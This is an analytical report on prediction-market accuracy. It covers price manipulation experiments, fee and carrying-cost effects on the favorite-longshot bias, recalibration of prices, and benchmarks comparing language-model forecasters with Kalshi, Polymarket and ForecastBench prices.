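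Inactivity isn't the only likely cause. Some traders may have treated the new price as information and changed their minds. Cautious traders would also leave part of the distortion in place even if they learned nothing from the new price, as in the two-camp example. When Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of 11 traders with log utility and raised the price from 50 to 55 cents, only about 40% of the increase reversed.

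Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, moving each price by 4 points. Prices again moved only partway back over six days, although this smaller experiment gave less precise estimates.

The two teams' results don't necessarily conflict. Popular markets seem to recover quickly from obvious attacks, but a small manipulated price change in a quiet market can last for months. The attacks on TradeSports were sudden, large and in a closely watched market, while a 5-point change on Manifold looked plausible and few people were there to question it. Rhode and Strumpf's 11 rounds of trades in Iowa were also too few to detect a small lasting effect.

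Nobody has run such an experiment in a market with millions of dollars at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi expect distortions there to last longer, because they would cost more to reverse and the trades behind them would look better informed. The Romney bettor's trades are the closest real example. On election night, the distortion lasted while the offers were in place and largely vanished when the trader withdrew them.

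### When biased money improves a price

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that biased traders can make a market more accurate by giving informed traders a reason to enter.

Suppose it takes 20,000 contracts to move a price by 1 cent, and researching the contract's true value costs $2,000. If the price is wrong by 2 cents, correcting it means trading 40,000 contracts at an average profit of 1 cent each. That earns only $400, so nobody does the research and the error remains. If biased bettors increase the error to 6 cents, a trader can earn $3,600 by correcting it, on 120,000 contracts at an average profit of 3 cents. That more than covers the research, so a trader does it and corrects the whole error, including the 2 cents that would have remained without the biased bettors.

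In 2012, traders on the other side profited from the Romney bettor's losses. The most profitable Intrade account made $867,059, mostly by backing Obama. Another made $61,871 while risking less than $10,000 by exploiting inconsistent prices among the candidates' contracts. Yet the price gap between Intrade and Betfair lasted for months, so these profits did not attract enough money to close it.

Informed traders also need cash on the right exchange when the mispricing occurs. At 7:30 p.m. on election night, exhausting the Romney bettor's offers would have taken more than $100,000, and traders could not send new money to Intrade at short notice.

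## What it costs to correct a wrong price: fees, position limits and waiting for resolution

A trader who knows that a 10-cent contract has a 12% chance of paying $1 can expect to make 2 cents by buying it. The trade is worth making only if fees, the bid–ask spread and the wait for the payout cost less than 2 cents in total. Nobody gains by correcting prices within a certain range around the true probability. This range is usually a few cents wide at most for a contract that resolves tomorrow, but it can be almost 20 cents wide for one that resolves in five years.

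### Trading fees

Through April 2025, as Bürgi and colleagues describe, Kalshi charged makers nothing and charged takers

0.07 · P · (1 − P)

dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. It rounded the total up to the next cent. The fee was highest at 50 cents, where it came to 1.75 cents, and it was 0.33 cents for contracts at both 5 cents and 95 cents. Before rounding, that was 6.7% of the price at 5 cents but only 0.35% at 95 cents.

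A taker who knows the true chance gains by buying YES only if that chance is higher than the price plus the fee, and by buying NO only if it is lower than the price minus the fee. If the true chance is 50%, takers have no reason to correct any price between about 48 and 52 cents. If it is 5%, the range is only 4.7 to 5.4 cents. The fee takes a large share of a longshot buyer's stake, but it does little to deter traders from correcting an overpriced longshot, because they buy NO at around 95 cents and pay a fee of a third of a cent.

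Kalshi still uses the 0.07 rate for takers on most contracts. It began charging makers after April 2025, and their rate is 0.0175 on contracts with a maker fee, according to 0xinsider. Takers pay half the usual rate on contracts about the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 stock indexes, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees*.

Polymarket applies the same formula to takers only, with a rate that depends on the subject. It charged almost nothing in earlier years, but by March 2026 it had fees in nearly every category, according to Prediction Hunt's *Polymarket Fees 2026* (2026). Contracts on geopolitics and world events still have no trading fees, as Polymarket's *Fees* confirms. The company's separate US exchange is much cheaper. As of April 2026, it charged takers 0.10% of the purchase price and paid makers the same amount, according to Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule*.

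PredictIt instead took 10% of a trader's profits, plus 5% of any money withdrawn. A buyer at a fair price P makes a profit of 1 − P dollars with probability P, so the 10% charge costs 0.10 · P · (1 − P) on average, which can be compared with the other fees. The table shows fees as a percentage of the purchase price, before rounding and without PredictIt's withdrawal fee. The Polymarket rates come from Prediction Hunt.

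| Fee | 5-cent contract | 50-cent contract | 95-cent contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, takers | 6.7% | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| Kalshi, makers (some contracts) | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Polymarket, crypto | 6.8% | 3.6% | 0.36% |
| Polymarket, politics | 3.8% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| Polymarket, sports | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Polymarket's US exchange | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| PredictIt in 2020, average at a fair price | 9.5% | 5.0% | 0.50% |

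#### How fees change the price

Fees also affect who trades, and therefore the price. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (2023) models a market whose traders have log utility and are right on average, so that without fees the price equals the true probability. It then adds different fees and solves for the new price.

A flat fee of 1 cent per contract pushed the prices of the least likely contracts to about 15% below their true chance. The fee is a much larger share of a 2-cent YES purchase than of a 98-cent NO purchase, so it drives away more YES buyers. Even at these lower prices, YES buyers lost about 25% after paying the fee. Kalshi's fee formula would raise about as much revenue, but it lowered the prices of the least likely contracts by only 3%, and their YES buyers lost about 3.5%. A 7% charge on winnings distorted prices slightly less than Kalshi's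 formula, but these buyers lost slightly more.

Each of these fees made longshots a worse purchase but also a little cheaper relative to their true chance. The fees can therefore explain why longshot buyers lose more per dollar after fees, but not why a contract worth 3 cents sells for 5. However, Whelan found that longshot prices rose slightly above the true chance when the exchange charged only winners and took a smaller share of the profit from longshot winners.

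The brokerage Robinhood still charges a flat fee of 2 cents per contract each way. InGame (2026) calculates that buying and later selling 100 contracts at 90 cents costs $4 in fees through Robinhood, compared with $1.26 on Kalshi. For a 5-cent contract, a 2-cent fee is 40% of the price.

In Whelan's model, the fee stops the people with the most accurate beliefs from trading, because their beliefs differ from the price by less than the fee. The price stays accurate only because the remaining traders' errors cancel out, and they may not cancel out in a real market.

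### Position limits

A position limit caps how much one trader may hold in a contract. Correcting a wrong price can still be profitable under a limit, but the profit may be too small to justify the effort. In 2020, PredictIt capped each trader at $850 per contract and allowed only 5,000 people to trade each one.

When Trump's Arizona contract still cost 14 cents after the election, a trader who was certain that Biden had won the state could have spent $850 on NO at 86 cents and later collected $988. PredictIt would have taken $14 of the profit and another $49 when the trader withdrew the money, leaving a profit of $76.

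At lower prices, the fees alone were enough to stop new customers from correcting the error. If Trump's price had been 5 cents, someone who deposited $95 and bought 100 NO contracts would have had $99.50 after the charge on profits but only $94.53 after the withdrawal fee, a loss despite being right. Traders who planned to keep using their accounts could put off the withdrawal fee, so longshots with no chance could still fall below 5 cents, but only if existing customers corrected the prices.

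PredictIt has since raised its cap to $3,500, which would increase the Arizona profit to about $310. Kalshi and Polymarket have no comparable cap, although Le notes that Kalshi places some constraints on positions.

### Money locked up until resolution

Waiting for a contract to resolve often costs a trader more than fees do. This carrying cost is the return the trader gives up while money is locked in the contract. At 4% a year, a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to about $1.22 in five years.

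A trader who buys YES pays P now and receives q on average at resolution. The same money invested elsewhere would have grown to P · b. If the trader cares only about expected profit, buying YES makes sense when

q > P · b, which means P < q / b

NO costs 1 − P and pays 1 − q on average, so buying NO makes sense when

1 − q > (1 − P) · b, which means P > 1 − (1 − q) / b

If the true chance is 10%, a trader who knows this does better buying Yes than leaving the money in the bank only when Yes costs less than 0.10 / 1.217, or 8.2 cents. Buying No beats the bank only when Yes costs more than 1 − 0.90 / 1.217, or 26.0 cents. Kalshi's taker fee widens the range where the bank is the better choice to between 7.7 and 27.4 cents.

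The range is lopsided because NO costs much more than YES for a longshot, so betting against it ties up more money. The width is 1 − 1/b, or 17.8 cents in this example, whatever the true chance is, but most of the range lies above the true chance for an unlikely event and below it for a likely one. A contract with a 90% chance could trade anywhere from 74.0 to 91.8 cents. Carrying costs can therefore produce a favorite–longshot bias even if every trader knows the true chance.

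The range is wider when resolution is further away. For the 10% contract, it runs from 9.6 to 13.5 cents with one year to go, and is less than half a cent wide with one month to go.

These bounds assume that the trader holds the contract until it resolves. Someone who expects the error to disappear within a month gives up only a month's interest, but relies on others to correct the price. The bounds also don't determine where the price will settle between them. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) derives the conditions for trading and simulates markets of 10,000 traders with different beliefs. In the simulations, carrying costs moved the price toward 50 cents, whether traders were risk-neutral or had log utility.

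#### A contract on the Second Coming

Polymarket listed a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and it traded for a time at around 3 cents. If the true chance was effectively zero, the upper bound is 1 − 1/b, or 3.8 cents with a full year to go and a 4% annual return available elsewhere. A trader who bought NO for 97 cents at the start of the year would have made 3.1% by the end of it, less than that 4%. Betting against a 3-cent price became the better investment only from late March, with about nine months left.

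This explains why traders who thought the price was absurd left it alone, but not why anyone was buying YES. Some buyers may have been joking or gambling. Eric Neyman suggested in 2025 that others were speculating on the carrying cost. If NO holders later wanted their money for better bets, they would have to sell NO or buy YES to close their positions, and either would push up the YES price. Someone who had bought YES at 3 cents could then sell at a profit even if the event had become no more likely.

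### Interest on positions

An exchange can narrow the range by paying interest on open positions. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reports that Kalshi has done so since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. In February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket paid 4%. DeFi Rate reports that ForecastEx pays about half a percentage point less than the Fed's interest rate. DeFi Rate also describes ForecastEx as the only exchange that pays interest, but Maresca cites Kalshi's and Polymarket's own announcements of their interest payments.

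If the exchange pays as much interest as the trader could earn elsewhere, and the price stays the same until resolution, waiting costs nothing. Kalshi pays 3.25%, so a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere would still ignore some errors. For the contract with a 10% chance and a five-year wait, Kalshi's interest shrinks the range of prices the trader would leave uncorrected from 8.2–26.0 cents to about 9.6–13.5 cents, the same as for a one-year wait without interest.

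The benefit is smaller for a trader with better alternatives. Someone who expects to earn 10% a year from stocks would still not trade at prices between about 7 and 36 cents. The interest is also uncertain, because exchanges pay it on a position's current value. If a trader spends $500 on contracts at 50 cents and the price drops to 25 cents, the exchange pays interest on only $250.

When Maresca wrote, no contract opened after these policies began had run for two years, so he tested the policies in a simulation. The ten traders were all versions of GPT-5.2, told to have a medium or high tolerance for risk. Each started with $10,000 and received private clues about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and put their remaining cash into a safe asset or a risky one. Maresca ran 100 markets under each of four conditions.

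| Time to resolution | Interest | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 75% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 17% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 62% |

Lengthening the wait added 0.72 points to the average error, and paying interest removed about 83% of that increase. The percentage is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the improvement runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points. Interest had a much clearer effect on participation. Without it, the traders mostly stayed out of the two-year market, and the price ended up further from both their own beliefs and the truth.

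Maresca concludes that earlier research may have exaggerated how much long waits distort prices, because a theoretical model predicted an error of about 6 points in this setting. But his traders only read that the market would last two years. They didn't have to pass up better opportunities while their money was tied up, and they weren't habitual gamblers. The simulation is good evidence that interest attracts money to long contracts, but weaker evidence of how inaccurate prices on real exchanges are.

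### Long-dated contracts on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested their theory on 512,612 trades in 1,787 Intrade contracts that opened between 2002 and 2007. They sorted contracts on the same election or competition into 597 groups, drew ten trades from each, and treated each group as a single unit when calculating margins of error.

Page and Clemen found that contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. The errors were larger for political contracts, which paid out 10.9% and 92.8% of the time at those prices. Prices were reasonably accurate close to resolution and least accurate when more than 100 days remained. Trading volume had no detectable effect on accuracy once time and subject were accounted for.

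The direction of these errors fits the theory, but a 4% carrying cost is too small to explain their size. A contract that costs 80 cents and has an 87.4% chance of paying out returns 9% on average. The average contract lasted 205 days, so even a buyer who held one for that whole time would have earned the equivalent of 17% a year.

Page and Clemen did a similar check by simulating bets. They used the older half of the contracts to find the pattern, then bet on the newer half. Buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every one priced below it returned 9.55% on average, just enough for a trader who required 25% a year for tying up the money. A more complicated rule, based on the exact shape of the errors in the older data, returned 5.25%, just enough for a trader who required 15% a year.

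Active bettors have more reason than savers to require returns that high. If a trader makes 2% per bet and can place five bets, one after another, in the time a long contract takes to resolve, buying the long contract means giving up a return of more than 10%. People who enjoy betting also miss the fun of placing four more bets. This may be why the bias persisted even though Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000.

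But time to resolution may matter for another reason: traders have less information about distant events and may misjudge how much that information is worth. The theory also fails at extreme prices. People paid more than 95 cents for contracts that were a year from resolution, which the theory rules out when interest rates are 5%. Page and Clemen suggest that the few who trade at such prices are gambling or trying to influence what others think.

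### Prices by subject and time to resolution

In Le's study, the pattern depends on the subject. The table gives his calibration slopes for Kalshi, which supplied 64.7 million of his 353 million trades. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50 cents.

| Subject | 3–6 hours before resolution | 12–24 hours | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
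| Sports | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

In every subject except entertainment, slopes measured more than a month before resolution were higher than slopes measured on the last day, which is the pattern carrying costs should produce. The difference was largest in sports.

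In politics, by contrast, the slope was already 1.83 between two days and a week before resolution. A 70-cent price at that point has odds of 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. Raising those odds to the power of 1.83 gives 4.71, or a probability of about 82.5%, assuming the regression's intercept is zero.

Costs can't explain an error that large. At 4% annual interest, holding a 70-cent contract for a week costs 0.05 cents in lost interest, and Kalshi's taker fee is 1.5 cents. If the true chance was 83%, a buyer would have made about 11 cents on average after costs, a 15% return in a week. Le also calculates that fees averaged 1.18 cents per contract in politics and 1.33 cents in sports, so they don't explain why political prices were so much worse.

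#### How certain the politics result is

Either political traders passed up a lot of money or the true error was smaller than the slope suggests. Le's checks don't rule out the second explanation. When he accounted for trades on the same event sharing an outcome, the margins of error became about 50 times as large, and roughly half of the variation in slopes across subjects, times and trade sizes proved to be noise. Politics still stood out from the other subjects.

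Even these margins are probably too narrow. Le groups the political trades into 850 events, but many belong to the same few elections. The Kalshi data run from July 2021 to December 2025 and include only one presidential election. Suppose traders in 2024 had correctly given Trump a 60% chance in each of several closely linked states. He won them all, so the data would show 60-cent contracts that paid out every time, and the slope would be well above 1 even though the prices were right. Electoral College contracts did have some of the highest slopes, between 1.53 and 2.87.

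Polymarket's political prices had an average slope of 1.45, but this evidence is only partly independent because the two exchanges covered many of the same contests. Page and Clemen's result is more helpful because it comes from a different exchange and from elections about two decades earlier, and politics was the worst-calibrated subject there too. The direction of the political error is therefore fairly well supported, but there is much less support for the specific correction from 70% to 83%.

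In Kalshi's political contracts, Le found a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. If large bets make political prices worse, tighter position limits might improve them. But limits would also restrict the traders who correct errors, and the pattern wasn't statistically reliable on Polymarket. Le doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to recommend a change.

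### Gaps that guarantee a profit

An arbitrage is a set of trades that makes money whatever happens. Arbitrage opportunities are useful evidence about trading costs because identifying them doesn't require an estimate of an event's true probability.

Fees would have taken most of the 3-cent gap between Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices for a Democratic Senate just before the 2026 midterms. A trader who bought YES on Kalshi at 69 cents and NO on Polymarket at 28 cents would have paid a 1.5-cent fee on Kalshi and a 0.8-cent politics fee on Polymarket. That would have left 0.7 cents on an outlay of 99 cents, before accounting for the bid–ask spread and the risk that the two exchanges resolve the question differently. A trader who could use Polymarket's US exchange at the same price would have kept about 1.5 cents.

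Price gaps within one exchange are easier to close than gaps between two. If the YES contracts on all the candidates in a race cost more than $1 in total, a trader on Polymarket can sometimes turn $1 into one YES contract on each candidate and sell them all immediately, so no money stays locked up. Trading on a gap between two exchanges ties up money on both until resolution. If resolution is two years away and the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a pair of contracts that is certain to pay $1 is worth buying only if it costs less than 92.5 cents.

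Oriol Saguillo and colleagues searched Polymarket's trading records for both kinds of inconsistency that can arise on a single exchange: prices within one market that didn't add up to $1 across all possible outcomes, and prices that conflicted between markets with logically connected outcomes. Their 2025 paper estimates that traders made about $40 million by exploiting these errors, which were therefore common enough to support professional arbitrage. The estimate doesn't include gaps that traders left alone because the profit was too small or would take too long to collect.

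Traders could also collect the money more easily then because Polymarket charged very low fees. Its newer fees may let larger price inconsistencies last, but they also help pay makers, whose offers narrow the bid–ask spread.

### Overpriced longshots without fees

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshot buyers on Polymarket lost money even without fees, and that they lost more where traders could share collateral between contracts. Sharing collateral lowers the cost of correcting a price, so if costs were the main cause of overpriced longshots, those losses should have been smaller.

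The result on fees does not rule out an effect from carrying costs. With all dollars pooled, the average longshot cost 1.17 cents and its buyers lost 19%, or only 0.23 cents per contract. A trader on the other side pays 98.83 cents for NO and makes 0.23% on average. A savings account paying 4% a year earns that in about three weeks. So even with no fee, a typical longshot wasn't worth correcting if it had more than about three weeks to run.

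The result on shared collateral is harder to reconcile with the idea that locked-up money keeps longshots expensive. Suppose an election has 20 minor candidates, each priced at 1.17 cents. Buying NO on all of them would normally cost $19.77. At most one of them can win, so at least 19 of the NO contracts must pay out, and with shared collateral the trader locks up only 77 cents. The expected profit of about 4.5 cents is then a 6% return, enough to cover a wait of well over a year. If locked-up money were the cause, these events should have had the smallest losses.

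Neither comparison is an experiment, and the pooled loss on contracts without fees could be zero, given its uncertainty. But the results suggest that costs mostly allow overpricing to persist, and that something else, such as mistaken beliefs or a preference for long odds, causes it.

On Kalshi, these costs were too small to make correcting the error unprofitable. Bürgi and colleagues' estimates imply that a 5-cent YES contract within ten days of resolution was worth about 3.4 cents. A taker who bought NO at 95 cents would have made an average of 1.3% after the fee, or about 60% a year if they could repeat the bet every ten days. The likely obstacle was the small size of most Kalshi markets. A trader might have been able to stake $1,000 on a typical contract, for an expected profit of $13 and a 3.4% chance of losing the whole stake.

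## Correcting market prices and combining them with models

A forecaster who thinks a market's prices are biased can still use them. They can work out from past contracts how far to correct a new price, then take a weighted average of the corrected price and a model's forecast.

### Recalibrating a price

Recalibration uses the same regression that measures the calibration slope. The forecaster collects past contracts of the same kind, records their prices at a similar time to resolution, and estimates the intercept a and the slope b. A new price then goes into

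logit(corrected probability) = a + b · logit(price)

Suppose the intercept a is −0.2 and the slope b is 1.2. A price of 70 cents has log odds of 0.85, which the correction changes to 0.82, or a probability of 69%. A price of 30 cents has log odds of −0.85, which become −1.22, or 23%. The slope moves both prices away from 50 cents and the intercept lowers both, so the two effects nearly cancel for the favorite and add up for the longshot. Applying only the slope would raise the favorite to 73%. Le therefore advises keeping the intercept unless it is close to zero.

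The fairest way to test a correction is to fix a and b before the new results are known. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, using data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Their Brier scores add up the squared errors on every possible outcome of a question, so they run from 0 to 2. In the last season, a play-money market of elite forecasters scored 0.173. Setting a = 0 and b = 1.32, the slope that had worked best on similar markets the season before, improved the score to 0.161. The best slope in hindsight, 1.75, would have scored 0.158, so the earlier slope achieved most of the possible improvement.

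#### When the estimate is too noisy

A correction can also make a price worse. When the slope b is near 1, the error in an uncorrected price is roughly proportional to b − 1, and the error left after a correction is proportional to the error in the estimate of b. Correcting the price therefore helps on average only if the true slope differs from 1 by more than the estimate's standard error. If the true slope is 1.2 and the standard error is 0.3, the uncorrected price is more accurate on average.

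Because the true slope is unknown, it is sensible to move the estimate part of the way back toward 1, and further when the estimate is noisier. About half of the variation in Le's slopes was noise, which suggests moving them roughly halfway. His slope of 1.83 for political contracts a few days before resolution then becomes 1.42, and a 70-cent price is corrected to 77% instead of 83%.

### Averaging a model and a market

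The simplest way to combine two forecasts on the logit scale is

logit(combined) = w · logit(model) + (1 − w) · logit(price)

where w is the model's weight. Benter's horse-racing formula is a more flexible version of this.

Suppose the price is 10 cents, the model gives 2%, and the model's weight is one third. The log odds are −2.20 for the price and −3.89 for the model. Their weighted average is −2.76, which corresponds to a probability of 5.9%. A weighted average of the probabilities would be 7.3%. Averaging the log odds gives a lower answer because going from 10% to 2% is a large change in the odds, from 1:9 to 1:49.

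That sensitivity is risky if the model is overconfident. If it gave 0.01% instead of 2%, the combined estimate would fall to 1.1%, even though two thirds of the weight is on a market price of 10 cents. A forecaster should therefore recalibrate both inputs before combining them, or do both at once by fitting the intercept and both weights in one regression.

In such a regression, the weights don't have to add up to 1. If two people start at 50% and each finds a different clue that raises their estimate to 70% (odds of 2.33 to 1), the clues together imply odds of 2.33², or about 5.4 to 1, which is 84%. The correct weights are then 1 and 1, and averaging would give only 70%. If they had both found the same clue, 70% would be right and the weights should add up to 1. Models and traders use much of the same information, so the sum of their weights should usually be closer to 1 than to 2.

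#### How much weight a worse forecast deserves

A model that is less accurate than the market can still deserve some weight. For a plain average of probabilities, the Brier score of the combination is exactly

w · B(model) + (1 − w) · B(market) − w(1 − w) · D

where each B is a forecaster's own Brier score and D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The more they disagree, the more the average gains. The best weight for the model is

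w = 1/2 − [B(model) − B(market)] / 2D

which is above zero as long as the model's score is worse than the market's by less than D.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) estimated such a weight for a language-model system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. The test used 322 contracts on politics, economics and technology from a large prediction market, with forecasts on five dates for each. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. The best weight on the system was 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47), and the combination scored 0.106. By the formula above, the system and the market typically disagreed by about 21 percentage points, so the system's forecasts weren't just copies of the market price.

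The exact weight matters little here, since equal weights would have scored about 0.107, still better than the market alone. But the interval may be too narrow, because all the contracts resolved within the same seven weeks and the five forecasts for each contract share one outcome. Alur and colleagues also recalibrated their system's forecasts but not the market's prices, so part of the gain could come from correcting prices that were too close to 50% rather than from new information.

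They repeated the exercise on 76 questions from several forecasting sites, where their system was more accurate than the market. The interval for the system's weight in the combination ran from 0.42 to 1.00, and the combination scored 0.079, worse than the system's 0.075. The system's score matches that of a version that had been given the market price, which would explain why adding the price again didn't help. With so few questions, a round weight chosen in advance is safer than an estimated one.

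### People's stated probabilities against markets

In a prediction poll, forecasters state probabilities instead of trading, and a statistical procedure combines those probabilities. The intelligence tournament let researchers compare prediction polls and markets on the same questions.

In *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a play-money market or a poll to forecast 261 events over two seasons. The market price was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the most accurate forecasts came from polling teams of up to 15 people and combining their forecasts with an algorithm.

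The algorithm discarded old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the average away from 50%. In the settings used for the tournament's last season, the most accurate ordinary forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. The final adjustment away from 50% used a slope of 1.5, which turns an average of 70% into 78%.

Team polls were more accurate than the market when questions were months from resolving, but the two were about equally accurate in the last few weeks. One likely reason is that traders preferred to spend their limited play money on questions that would resolve soon.

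#### Thin trading

A third-season experiment suggests that part of the market's problem was too few trades. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned over 1,300 people to two kinds of play-money market covering the same 147 questions. One used an order book, as Kalshi does. In the other, an automated market maker always offered a price, so traders never had to wait for someone to trade with.

The automated market scored 0.211 and the order book 0.245. The order book did worst relative to the automated market on questions with fewer than 100 traders, although the gap was only weakly related to the number of traders overall. The researchers estimated that the automated market's lead shrank from about 0.043 when a question opened to 0.009 just before it resolved.

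The last season therefore compared polls with automated markets on 136 questions. The table shows Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale. The elite groups were mostly people who had finished in the top 2% in earlier seasons, and they were about a third the size of the ordinary groups.

| Forecasters | Market | Poll, simple average | Poll, full algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.203 |
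| Elite | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.156 |

Choosing better forecasters improved scores by about 0.045. The average difference between polls and markets was a third as large and could have been luck. The comparison also favored the polls, because their algorithm included a recalibration step and the market prices were not recalibrated. After recalibration, the elite market scored 0.161, only 0.005 worse than the elite poll.

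#### Asking the traders

Comparing a poll with a market is harder when different people take part in each, because they may know different things. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using the same people for both. Participants in one of the tournament's markets stated their own probability whenever they placed an order. Combining these probabilities with the market price was significantly more accurate than using the price alone, so Dana and colleagues conclude that the price didn't efficiently incorporate everything the traders believed.

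A trader's stated belief shows how far their estimate is from the price, which a purchase does not. An algorithm can weight that belief by the trader's record instead of their wealth.

All these markets used play money, and the typical question in the third season had about 75 to 80 traders. The results are therefore a better guide to thinly traded contracts on Kalshi or Polymarket than to contracts on a presidential election.

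### Language models against market prices

Whether a language-model system can see, and therefore copy, the market price affects its score more than almost anything else.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing the market price affected systems' forecasts on 265 resolved Polymarket questions. Each question was priced between 10 and 90 cents on the forecast date, which was between a week and three months before resolution. With the price hidden, the best system scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, compared with 0.189 for the market (lower is better). Both were slightly worse than answering 50% every time. With the price visible, the systems scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market.

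These scores probably understate what language models can do. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested, each system could make only three web searches, and the filter that kept out news from after the forecast date was strict. In one published example, the filter blocked two pages for a system forecasting a US–Iran meeting in June 2026, and the system relied on material from the 2024 campaign and earlier.

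#### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a continuously updated test that takes half its questions from four forecasting sites. For these questions, it normally shows forecasters the site's probability from ten days before the forecast is due. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that a system from the company Cassi was the first to rank above the median superforecaster on these questions. The institute warned that the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024 and that the evidence suggested parity more than superiority.

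*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the accuracy of individual entries with that of the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after allowing for the number of tests.

ForecastBench also ran its own basic models with and without the market price. The typical result, converted to a Brier score, was 0.235 without the price and 0.102 with it. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 0.085. Most of the models' apparent skill therefore came from the price, and their adjustments to it reduced accuracy.

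Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to showing a real advantage over the market. Cassi's p-value was 0.004 before correcting for the many entries. Dominus argues that no correction is needed because other people had already singled Cassi out. But the institute singled it out for its high rank on ForecastBench, which was probably based on many of the same questions, so this wasn't an independent prediction. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, because the test included them from the start. They scored 0.083 against the market's 0.100, but on only 57 questions.

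Even a clear win here wouldn't show that a system beats a liquid market. The four sources include Polymarket, but also Manifold, which uses play money, and Metaculus, which isn't a market. Entrants from outside the institute also don't disclose whether they looked up newer prices.

#### Other comparisons

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built Prophet Arena, a test that gives models recent news and Kalshi prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports results for 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports. GPT-5, the best of the five models it highlights, scored 0.184 against Kalshi's 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Some models did better than the market when events were far from resolution, but prices absorbed late news faster than the models did.

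The table collects these results. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the questions differ between rows. The live test by Alur and colleagues covered contracts whose outcomes were still unknown when the system made its forecasts.

| Test | Price visible? | Systems | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afifi and colleagues, 265 questions | No | 0.254 (best) | 0.189 |
| Afifi and colleagues, 265 questions | Yes | 0.186–0.215 | 0.189 |
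| ForecastBench's basic models | No | 0.235 (typical) | 0.085 |
| ForecastBench's basic models | Yes | 0.102 (typical) | 0.085 |
| Prophet Arena, 1,367 events | Yes | 0.184 (GPT-5) | 0.187 |
| Alur and colleagues, live test, 64 contracts | No | 0.100 | 0.111 |

The last row shows the most encouraging result for language models, since the system couldn't see the price and couldn't have found the outcome online. But 64 contracts are too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

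Language models have caught up faster with human experts than with markets. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI systems finished almost level with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialized AI systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind them. But matching these forecasters is not the same as beating a liquid market, and none of the tests above shows that a language model reliably does that. There is stronger evidence for combining a model's forecast with the market price, as Alur and colleagues did.

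### Where corrections fail

A bias may shrink once traders know about it. Suppose a forecaster estimates a slope of 1.3, and traders then remove the bias by betting against it. The old correction would still turn a 70-cent price into 75%, even though the correct probability would now be 70%. There is some evidence that the longshot bias on Kalshi weakened in early 2025, and Le considers it an open question whether his slopes are stable. Estimating the slope from only recent contracts reduces the risk of applying an outdated correction but makes the estimate noisier.

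Corrections also transfer badly between subjects. Le's slopes imply correcting a 70-cent weather contract a few hours before resolution down to about 65%, but correcting a 70-cent political contract up. Slopes from other subjects predicted those for a given subject poorly. Even within politics, slopes ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration and from 1.19 to 4.02 for governors' races, depending on the time to resolution.

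Alur and colleagues found a similar problem when they recalibrated their language model's forecasts. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a correction fitted to the other questions in the same set improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.107. A correction fitted to a different set achieved only about half that gain. A fixed slope of 1.73, taken from earlier research, did nearly as well as the correction fitted to the same set.

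A better probability isn't always worth trading on. After Kalshi's taker fee, buying at 70 cents makes money on average only if the true chance is above 71.5%. If the correction has no intercept, its slope must be at least 1.08 to reach that, before counting the cost of waiting for resolution. A reader who only wants the probability pays no fee and can benefit from a smaller correction, though the gain may be tiny, as it was for Polymarket's weather contracts.

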